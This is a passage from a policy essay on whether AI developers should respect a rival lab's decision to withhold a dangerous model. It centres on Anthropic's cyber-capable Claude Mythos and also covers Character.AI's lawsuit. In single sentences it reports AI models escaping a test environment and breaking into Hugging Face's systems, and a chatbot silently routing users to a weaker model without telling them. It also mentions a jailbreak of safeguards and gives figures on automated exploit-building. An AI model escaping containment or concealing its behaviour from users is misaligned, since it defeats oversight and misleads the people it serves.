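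Independent tests are even better evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated attack on a company network. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. After that result, a developer with an equivalent model could hardly dismiss Anthropic's warning as publicity.

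### The argument from norms

A later developer that has tested its model thoroughly and knows that the warning was mistaken may still have a reason to respect the first lab's refusal, because doing so could make labs more willing to withhold dangerous models in the future. This argument changed Leahy's mind. It assumes that respecting mistaken warnings now will help establish a custom of not punishing caution, that some future model will be truly dangerous, and that the lab that builds it will be more willing to withhold it if competitors have followed that custom.

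The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Suppose only one warning in twenty is right, respecting a mistaken warning deprives the public of 2 units of benefit, and ignoring the correct one would cause 100 units of harm. Respecting the nineteen mistaken warnings then deprives the public of 38 units of benefit. That is worthwhile if it makes developers 50 percentage points more likely to respect the correct warning, which prevents 50 units of expected harm, but not if it makes them only 20 points more likely, which prevents 20.

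Developments after 2019 somewhat support the pessimistic figure. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at NVIDIA, thought staged release had done little good for GPT-2, which was easy to copy, but might set a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how the industry instead came to test models and add safeguards before releasing them. Seven years after GPT-2, Anthropic, several of whose founders had worked at OpenAI in 2019, withheld Mythos. The idea of withholding models therefore survived, but that is little evidence that competitors will respect another developer's decision to withhold.

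A custom of respecting every warning would also let a lab keep competitors out of a market for as long as it liked by issuing false warnings. The custom is easier to defend if it only requires other labs to delay for a limited time and respond seriously to the first lab's reasons.

Competition can also prevent companies from being cautious. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, explains how. If one company spends less on safety to move faster, its competitors fall behind unless they do the same. They may all end up roughly where they started, but with riskier products.

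Their analysis compares a company's gains in four situations. Suppose it gains 10 units if it and its competitor both withhold a model, nothing if it withholds alone, 7 if it releases alone and 3 if both release. If *p* is the chance that the competitor withholds, withholding is worth 10*p* on average and releasing is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*). Withholding is therefore better if *p* is above 50%.

Askell and colleagues identify five things that make cooperation more likely:

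- more trust that the other company will cooperate (a higher *p*);
- a larger gain when both cooperate;
- a smaller loss from cooperating alone;
- a smaller gain from taking advantage of the other's cooperation;
- a worse result when neither cooperates.

In the example, if customers or courts reduce the gain from releasing alone from 7 to 5, the trust required falls from 50% to about 38%. If the gain rises to 12, no amount of trust is enough, and appeals to good customs will fail unless someone changes the incentives.

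When a company visibly trusts a competitor, or visibly withdraws its trust, it gives the competitor a reason to do the same. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, so that a single misunderstanding doesn't end cooperation. They also note that industry self-regulation works better when an authority backs it. They contrast Responsible Care, a scheme in the chemical industry, with the more successful Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

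### The case against deference

A strict duty to defer would give every lab a veto. Suppose a release is truly worth +1 and any of five labs can block it for everyone. If the labs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks it is 58%, the same as the chance of a wrongful release in the earlier example. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem with the sign reversed, and give vetoes in the United Nations Security Council as an example. But a lab can lift its veto when it learns more, whereas nobody can recall published weights, and this difference justifies some delay but not a permanent one.

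The first lab's decision to withhold may itself be a unilateral error. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to obtain a similar one. Well-funded attackers may steal, distil or buy an equivalent sooner than the small organisations that need it for defence. In the baseline case, Commey assumes that such attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having one and a defender 50%, so an immediate release would have given new access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

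These rates are assumptions, and the comparison leaves out opportunistic criminals. Commey expects them to have almost no substitutes, so they would get nearly the full benefit of a release. Still, the first lab should ask whom its decision delays, and if it has not, a later developer may reasonably give the decision less weight.

Self-interest is harder to assess. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many people in the labs are sincere about safety, but notes that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Some safeguards serve both safety and commercial interests. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flagged a request as possible distillation, it switched to a weaker model without telling the user. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate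 AI Power* reports that researchers called this an attempt to hamstring open-source work and that Anthropic apologised.

If every large lab agreed to withhold the same capability, they might protect both the public and their own prices. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) acknowledged that conformity can strengthen powerful groups whose members would do less harm if they couldn't cooperate, such as a criminal cartel.

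The first lab may also keep using the model it withheld. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models, including one it had not released, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* observes that a model can be a threat long before its release. Competitors can also fairly complain if a lab profits internally from an ability that it asks them to forgo. But these are reasons to control the first lab more strictly. If a second developer published an equivalent model, it would add a public danger without removing the internal one.

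*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects to conformity more generally. Many people who defied their contemporaries did great good, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. The essay argues that the pressure to conform is already strong, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse happened to offset the excess.

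*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that the curse does most damage where society has no later checks to catch dangers, so the principle matters most there. A researcher who finds a promising drug should usually pass it on despite some doubts, because later trials provide such a check. Armstrong expects checks to be missing for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He thought that future AI would combine all three, though the AI of 2016 did not. By this test, a later developer has little reason to defer over a model that could at worst produce more spam, and far more reason over one that might help someone start an epidemic.

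The same test counts against treating one refusal as a general rule. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* complained in April 2026 that critics were basing a broad policy against open-weight models on many unknowns about Mythos. Anthropic's decision was evidence about models with similar hacking abilities, and most open-weight models had nothing comparable.

### Who should judge the risk

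The first lab knows its model best, but its staff may disagree about what to do with it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* relayed a report by the news site Axios about disputes inside both companies. Some employees wanted to keep the newest models for internal use, some wanted to stop developing them, and several thought executives had lost touch with the risks. A later developer usually sees the final decision but not this dissent.

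Other AI researchers can check a lab's methods and try to reproduce its results. Many of them doubted OpenAI's 2019 warning that GPT-2 could be misused. But they were experts on language models rather than on fraud or propaganda, so they could better judge what GPT-2 could write than what criminals would do with it.

Specialists in the harm a withheld model might cause know more about the danger, but they often have too little access to the model to assess it. After the Mythos announcement, Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* asked how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic's examples were typical, and a tool that raises thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Bostrom and colleagues noted in 2013 that outsiders can't weigh a dangerous piece of information until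 someone gives it to them, which may be what the decision to withhold is meant to prevent. A lab can reduce this problem by giving a few trusted specialists confidential access.

Governments have intelligence about attackers and can bind every developer in their territory. Leahy, who had made his own decision about GPT-2, was by April 2026 working for ControlAI, which campaigns for AI regulation. In Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian article based on TIME's reporting, he argues that companies should not make such decisions, just as they do not decide how much toxic pollution may go into his child's drinking water.

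But governments have interests of their own. Mint points out that the US government has long hoarded software flaws that others haven't discovered, to use against adversaries, and would no longer be able to exploit some of them if companies used Mythos to repair their software. Governments may also give the decision to the wrong office. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, objected that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress in July 2026, would put a Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and exclude CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models.

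No single group is competent to decide whether a model should be released. The lab and independent testers can establish what the model does, and specialists can estimate how much that would help an attacker, but none of them has special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. That is a political decision, and if no government has made it, a developer that publishes the weights makes it for everyone.

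### What the first lab must explain

A lab that withholds a model and expects other developers to do the same must give them enough evidence to assess its decision. It should name the harm it fears and describe its tests, including results that weaken its case, such as a high rate of false alarms. It should also compare the model with tools that attackers already have. Anthropic published a 245-page technical document with its Mythos announcement, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, but critics could not find the false-alarm rate they needed.

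Askell and colleagues do not think labs should publish everything. They suggest that companies explain their release decisions, admit outside visitors, and open up gradually enough that neither side risks much at any one step. A lab can also let an independent tester confirm a dangerous result.

A lab that withholds a model should state what would end the restriction, such as a repair to vulnerable software, or when it will review the decision. Otherwise a later developer cannot tell whether to wait three months or indefinitely, and waiting indefinitely is much harder to justify.

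How far a later developer should defer depends on what the first lab has shown. If the lab only asserts that its model is dangerous, the later developer should ask questions and test its own model, but it need not wait indefinitely for an answer. If an independent body has confirmed specific results, the later developer should hold back until it can show that its own model does not pose the same danger or that circumstances have changed. Weaker evidence justifies a short delay when the possible harm is as severe and irreversible as an epidemic.

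## Whether wider access protects people: the dispute over Claude Mythos

A later developer may claim that its release makes people safer, not just that it adds no harm. The Grover group did so in 2019 when it published detectors of machine-written news along with its smaller generators. In 2026, companies and researchers had the same argument over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that finds and exploits flaws in software. This time, several of them tested how much of the withheld ability the public already had.

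### Three arguments for access

One argument for wider access is that defenders need the tools attackers will have. If criminals are going to obtain a tool that finds flaws in hospital software, the hospital's suppliers should have it at least as early, so they can repair the flaws. This assumes that the suppliers will use the tool, and that they can't get it unless it is released to everyone.

Another argument for wider access is that people outside a lab find mistakes that its staff miss, and the Mythos dispute produced an example. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small public models could recognise one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Chase Brower then pointed out on X that one of these models still reported a flaw after he gave it the repaired code. Fort repeated the test on six models, three times each, and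 they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Brower could not have checked Anthropic's claims about Mythos in the same way, because Mythos, unlike the model he tested, was not public.

The remaining argument is that a lab gains power by choosing who may use a model, because it also chooses whose software gets repaired first. The Stimson Center worries about governments' power too, since they can use safety rules to discipline a company they dislike or to cut off foreign countries that depend on its service.

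The needs for defence and scrutiny are reasons to give defenders and testers access, which a lab could do without opening the model to everyone. The worry about power is a more direct argument for general release, because somebody would control any list of approved users.

### When publication favours the defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publishing dangerous research reduces its misuse. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which several developers had used arguments from computer security to make the case for openness. Gokaslan, for instance, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that security researchers often wait before publishing a software flaw.

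Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but could not have produced it or obtained it elsewhere. Who they are depends on what the researchers publish. Finished code is most useful to attackers with little skill, while weights are most useful to those who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders gain from research only if it helps them find a fix and they can get that fix to the people at risk. Software often meets both conditions, because its makers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to users' computers automatically. Mechanical locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was for owners to replace their master-key systems by hand. For some dangers, nobody has a fix to distribute, and information such as a uranium centrifuge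 design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much misuse of AI would resemble the problem with the locks, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no company can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Detectors may help, but someone would have to run them on private calls, and forgers can test their fakes against a public detector until it fails to catch them.

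The paper also rejects part of the replaceability argument. It advises researchers who expect others to publish the same thing to ignore that expectation and ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That is a good question for choosing a norm, but it can't replace an estimate of marginal risk, which has to include what others are likely to do.

Mythos finds flaws in software, the field where Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to work best. But they were describing researchers who disclose a flaw after giving the software's maker time to repair it. A public tool that finds thousands of flaws allows no such delay, and it may find flaws faster than people can repair them. Whether releasing Mythos would help defenders more than attackers therefore depends largely on how fast repairs can reach users.

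### What Anthropic withheld, and why

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's own systems. On 7 April it announced the model but declined to release the weights or offer the model to the public as a service. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the model's skill in cybersecurity as the main reason, and adds in a footnote that the company's safety policy had not required the decision.

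Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They also tested whether models could write exploits, or working attacks, for flaws in Firefox that its makers had already fixed in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning.

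If so, a public release would have helped many more people than Shevlane and Dafoe's in-between group, because someone who could not understand an exploit could still ask the model for one.

Carlini and colleagues expected AI models like Mythos to follow the same course as fuzzers, programs that feed random input to other software until it crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but they have since become a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might benefit more from AI at first if labs released their models carelessly. They therefore argued that withholding Mythos would give selected partners time to repair the most important software before similar models became common.

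Anthropic may also have had a business reason for withholding Claude Mythos. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that the company was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If the report is right, Anthropic's refusal to release the model is weaker evidence that the model is dangerous.

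### Who got access

Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

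Tarre (2026) reported that in June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also dropped a rule that kept partners' findings inside the programme. Partners could now warn regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual standards for disclosing flaws.

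On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to the Stimson Center, it used the same underlying model, but its safeguards sent risky requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation to the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. The government responded with export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos because it was too complicated to apply them. 9to5Mac later reported the release of an upgraded version, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

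### How much public models could already do

If public models could already do everything Mythos did, withholding it would protect nobody and deprive some defenders of a useful tool. Three companies, Vidoc Security, AISLE and Semgrep, tested how much of Mythos's work public models could do. All three sell products or services for finding flaws in software, so they benefit if customers believe that a good system matters more than access to Mythos. They could test only the few flaws that Anthropic had described publicly, because more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired. Anthropic had chosen those examples to show Mythos at its best.

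Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on five repaired flaws, running each model three times on each flaw. Vidoc chose the file that contained the flaw. The model then divided the file into sections, and a separate copy of the model examined each section.

| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
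|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, a security library | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD, an operating system | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Not found in 3 runs |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Partial result | Partial result |
| wolfSSL, a security library | Partial result | Partial result |

A partial result could still be misleading. On wolfSSL, the closest run found a missing check in the right part of the code but misidentified what its absence allowed. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc did not try to build the full attack that Anthropic had described for FreeBSD, and it concluded that any remaining gap probably lay in building exploits. The article ends by recommending Vidoc's own product.

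AISLE made the task easier and used much smaller models. Fort cut out the relevant piece of code, added some explanation of what it did, and asked each of eight models to assess it in a single request. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure AI use). The OpenBSD flaw, which had gone unnoticed for 27 years, was much harder to find. One model explained it fully and another partly. A third, which had done well on FreeBSD, said the OpenBSD code was sound.

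Fort said his test did not show that these models could find and exploit a flaw by themselves. He argued that a well-designed system could narrow down where the models had to look, and that cheap models could then make up for their weaker analysis by examining more code.

### Finding a flaw without knowing where it is

Many readers objected that showing a model where a flaw is differs from having the model find it. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum post about AISLE's results, compared showing a model the flaw to asking it to tell a needle from a single straw instead of searching a haystack.

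False alarms matter because they can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly reports a flaw in two thirds of the sound functions, as Fort's six models did with the repaired code, would raise 6,660 false alarms. Only about one report in 670 would be correct. The real rate of false alarms would probably be lower, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed original and is unusually easy to misjudge. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms for ten real flaws.

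Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. It gave five models the whole file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times on each flaw. None of the 80 runs gave a fully correct answer, but some came close. On the FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4 identified the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 identified the right function in seven of its eight, but only after naming a different flaw.

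The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the function with the flaw. Four of 40 runs on OpenBSD then covered all three parts of the explanation, but in one of them the model concluded that the code was safe. Semgrep also pointed out that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaw worked, which is a much bigger hint than anyone would have in a real search.

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. The most likely reason is that Vidoc divided the file into sections and Semgrep did not. If so, the system around a model matters a great deal, as AISLE and Vidoc claim, and an attacker with a public model would need the skill to build such a system or would have to get one from someone else.

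Anthropic's own system was fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then assigned copies of the model to different files. Each copy could run the software to check suspected flaws, and another copy checked the results. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which cost under $20,000 in total, yielded the flaw and several dozen other findings.

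In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the objection with a free scanner that uses cheap models to check every file in a program. He first tried it on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired version only once. His additional rounds of checking had removed most of the false alarms. He then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD code and reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising results. Some were real, previously unreported flaws, and FreeBSD's developers confirmed at least one. All the scans and tests cost under $100.

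That is good evidence that cheap models can make real discoveries, but not that they can match Mythos. Fort had tuned his instructions to the type of error behind the FreeBSD flaw, which Anthropic had already published. His results do not include the harder OpenBSD flaw, and he acknowledged that his scanner would probably miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE had found.

None of these tests measured the ability that had most alarmed Anthropic, building working exploits. Semgrep's *Mythos* describes this as the model's biggest advance. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real, which rules out a false alarm. That proof helps a defender who has thousands of reports to sort through, but the exploit is also ready for an attacker to use.

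### Equivalents that followed

OpenMythos is public code for a model design based on guesses about how Mythos works, not an equivalent of Mythos. It comes without trained weights, so it can't find flaws or do anything else useful until somebody pays to train it, and the result might not resemble Mythos at all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos, and OpenAI offered it to the public with safeguards. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reported on 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable.

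Mythos and GPT-5.5 were further apart at building exploits. ExploitBench grades how far a model can get in turning each of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into an attack. Mythos reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 on only one or two. GPT-5.5 was therefore a close substitute for Mythos if a company wanted to find flaws in its own software, but a weaker one if an attacker wanted a finished exploit.

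Open-weight models were further behind. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that the leading ones trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag is counted from Anthropic's announcement, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos would arrive roughly between early August and early November.

In August an open-weight model beat Mythos at finding one type of flaw, which lets one user of a website open another user's records. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, it found more of the known flaws than Mythos and raised proportionately fewer false alarms, for $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep had scored Mythos by a different method and run it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The benchmark also tested only finding flaws, so it provides little evidence about exploits.

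### The critics and their answers

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in April that critics of open weights were exaggerating the danger of a public equivalent of Mythos. He estimated that running one would take about 100 specialised chips and cost around $10,000 a day, so it would not give every teenager a powerful weapon. He warned readers not to rely on these figures.

The cost would exclude many people, but not governments or organised criminals, who would not need to run the model all year. Carlini and colleagues described two exploits that Mythos had built from known flaws, each in about a day or less and for under $2,000. A company that rented out the open model could also divide the cost of the chips among many customers.

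Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* is less one-sided than its title suggests. He welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months between closed models and their open equivalents, and conceded that cyberattacks might be a point beyond which releasing weights becomes morally doubtful. He mainly objected to letting one private company determine the security of software the whole world uses. He argued that strong open models would at least help outsiders judge how dangerous Mythos was.

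The Stimson Center argued that restricting Mythos takes attention and money away from repairs. The US government had tightened its control over Mythos while proposing to cut $700 million from the agency that helps protect the country's computer systems. The Stimson Center also expected open models to catch up within a year, after which the restrictions would achieve little.

But a country can both restrict a model and pay for repairs. A restriction can provide time for repairs, and it is wasted if nobody makes them. The Stimson Center accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its argument about power is stronger, and it is supported by the events of June, when one government order led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 from everybody, including people who had done nothing wrong. If the weights had been published, nobody could have taken them away from those people, or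 from criminals.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie worried about the software that Anthropic's partners did not make. They wrote that Mythos probably works best on widely used programs like those in its training data. It may do worse on medical devices, industrial controls or a regional bank's software, but an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the knowledge the model lacks. They called for access for specialists in these fields, independent audits and more published data, but not for a release to everyone.

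Anthropic's June expansion partly addressed this concern by adding organisations from healthcare, power and water. Schneier's other main criticism was that Mythos was no better than its rivals. If he was right, the choice of partners mattered less than he feared, because a hospital supplier without Mythos could have used GPT-5.5, as far as OpenAI's safeguards allowed.

Schneier also distrusted the programme's results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, he complained that software makers had repaired almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the details. Anthropic had partly addressed this by promising to publish its findings within 135 days of reporting each flaw, a period that had not ended for flaws reported in April. It had also published coded fingerprints of some findings, so that outsiders could later confirm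 it had them at the time. Neither measure gives the false-alarm rate that critics wanted, which Anthropic could have disclosed without endangering anybody.

### What the delay achieved

Lambert had asked how much of the most important software people could repair during a few months of private access to Mythos. By June there was some evidence that the answer varied greatly depending on who was responsible for the software.

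Large companies made quick progress. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April, 271 of which Mythos had found. Anthropic reported that a release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies employ people to write patches and can send the patches directly to customers. By Shevlane and Dafoe's account, defenders should do best under these conditions.

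Open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, did much worse. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the programme had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 97 of them, or about 6%. At 50 repairs a month, they would need two and a half years to fix the remaining 1,499, and would fix 200 to 350 of them (13% to 23%) in the four to seven months before open-weight models caught up.

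The actual situation may be better than this, because maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first and AI can help them write the patches. It may also be worse, because a patch does not protect people who have yet to install it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos could build exploits from flaws that developers had already patched but that remained on many users' computers. A published patch can therefore help an attacker find the flaw on computers whose owners are slow to update.

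Even so, the delay was worthwhile because it gave Firefox's developers access to Mythos before attackers had an equivalent, which made the browser's users safer. But more time alone would do little for the open-source projects, which mostly needed people to check reports and write patches. A First lab that withholds a model to allow repairs should therefore help pay for them, as Anthropic did with its donations, and publish how many repairs remain.

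Anthropic also could not control how long the delay would last. Its plan depended on competitors' progress, and one competitor had a comparable public model within five weeks.

### The same capability under different safeguards

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 as a service with safeguards, which a criminal had to get past to misuse it. A finding that GPT-5.5 was close to Mythos in ability was therefore a reason for OpenAI to have strong safeguards, but judging whether they were strong enough requires tests by people trying to break them.

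Such tests can easily miss something. Anthropic knew its own model better than anyone, but a different company reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards three days after the release. A later developer that sells an equivalent model should expect the same and prepare by watching for attacks and deciding in advance when it would suspend the service.

Safeguards also weaken the argument that defenders need access. A filter that blocks requests to search for flaws blocks the hospital's supplier as well as the criminal. People who asked Fable 5 for help with a dangerous security task got an answer from the older model, so releasing Fable 5 did little to give defenders the ability that Anthropic had withheld. A developer can justify such a product by its usefulness to programmers, scientists and other customers, but not by a defensive ability it has blocked. To help defenders too, the developer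 has to exempt some of them from the filter, which means choosing whom to trust, as Anthropic did with Glasswing.

A later developer's responsibility therefore depends on what people can do with its product and when it releases it. A company that sells a well-guarded service while repairs are still under way adds some risk, since a few attackers may get through, but it can respond when they do. A company that publishes an equivalent model's weights at the same time gives attackers the model's full capabilities before many defenders have finished their repairs. Its case for publishing would be much stronger once most people had installed the important patches. Before choosing a date, it should ask the software's maintainers how many serious flaws they still have to fix and whether its release would help fix them.

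## Companies that sold what larger labs held back

OpenAI was a large company with its own staff to build and test safeguards when it offered a close equivalent of Claude Mythos in 2026. Much smaller companies had already built businesses on companion chatbots, face search engines and voice imitation software, using abilities that Google, Facebook, Microsoft or OpenAI had held back. A company that sells such a product has duties because it keeps control that a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights.

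### What selling adds to publishing

A seller can choose its customers, whereas a developer that posts weights publicly rarely knows who has downloaded them. The seller should turn away people the product is likely to hurt and people likely to hurt others with it, and it should check more thoroughly when the danger is greater. An "I am over 18" checkbox may be enough for a card game, but not for a chatbot that could draw a lonely 13-year-old into a sexual conversation.

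Selling a model also reaches people who would never install one themselves, and with enough users, rare harms happen often. Suppose that each month, one chatbot user in 100,000 has a conversation that ends in serious harm. That would be about one case every eight years among 1,000 hobbyists running the model at home, but about 200 a month for a company with 20 million users. The company should therefore look for rare harms before it expands, and search its records for them afterwards.

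Profit can pay for precautions, but it can also be a reason to skip them. A developer that gives its weights away earns nothing extra from heavy use, while a company that sells subscriptions may profit from customers who can't stop using its model. Such a company needs to measure harm separately from use, because unhealthy dependence on the product looks like success in its sales figures.

A company that sells access to a model through a paid interface keeps control of the model after the sale. Shevlane counts the ability to iterate among the strengths of this approach, since the developer can change the terms of use as it learns what goes wrong. Because the company can correct its product for every customer at once, it has little excuse for leaving a known danger in place.

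The company can also withdraw the product. Once it has learned of serious harm, it has to keep justifying its decision to continue selling. But some customers may depend on the product, so the company should give them notice and help where it can.

A developer can't escape these duties by publishing the weights instead, because it would be giving up its control knowingly.

### Google's chatbots and the founding of Character.AI

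In January 2020, Google withheld a chatbot called Meena on safety grounds. Two of its engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, then developed a successor, LaMDA, and in 2021 asked Google to release it. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. This account comes from a later lawsuit, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025).

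Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) raised similar concerns in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*. They warned that chatbots like Meena could produce offensive content, agree with harmful things the user had written, or give bad advice to someone asking for help in an emergency, which could be life-threatening. They also pointed out that developers often rated chatbots by how human or engaging they seemed, and that none of the usual measures directly took safety into account.

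Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies. Almost a year later, the company launched Character.AI, a website where users could talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, celebrities or invented people, and create characters of their own. A phone app followed in 2023. It was free, with a premium version for $9.99 a month, and was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

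Google had warned the founders directly, so they could not claim ignorance. They also knew the technology as well as anyone, and may sincerely have thought Google too cautious. If so, they had reason to test the product on the people Google's staff were worried about. Shazeer's public remarks suggest that speed mattered more to him. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025) quotes him as wanting to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can", and as saying on another podcast that the company would let people use the technology however they wanted.

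### Megan Garcia's lawsuit

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. According to her complaint, he became addicted to it within a couple of months and withdrew from his family and his basketball team. He talked mainly to characters based on the television series *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbots. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

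Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She argued that Character.AI had been designed to seem human and hold children's attention, and that it had no way to protect her son or alert an adult when he wrote about suicide. The company replied that it cared deeply about its users' safety (WUFT, 2025) and that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots produced.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on requests to dismiss the case and allowed most of it to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. Her ruling is therefore evidence about what the law may require, but not about what Character.AI did or why Setzer died.

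Conway held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Under Florida law, a person who creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control it. If Garcia's allegations were true, the company had created such a risk by releasing the chatbot, and could control it. This reasoning is close to the moral argument that a seller who keeps control of a product has continuing duties. Conway did not accept, however, that the company's control over the app was equivalent to having custody of Setzer, as a hospital has of a patient.

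The company also argued that Character.AI was a service, so the strict rules on defective products did not apply. Conway treated it as a product to the extent that Garcia's complaints were about the app's design rather than ideas expressed in the conversations. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. The company made these choices as a seller, and someone who published only the weights would not have made most of them.

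Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. FIRE, an American free-speech group, argued that this broke with a long tradition of giving new technologies the same protection as older ones. The question matters because a court that could punish any upsetting sentence might make chatbots useless for fiction. But Garcia's complaints about age checks and reporting would remain even if all the chatbot's output were protected speech.

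### How Google could be responsible too

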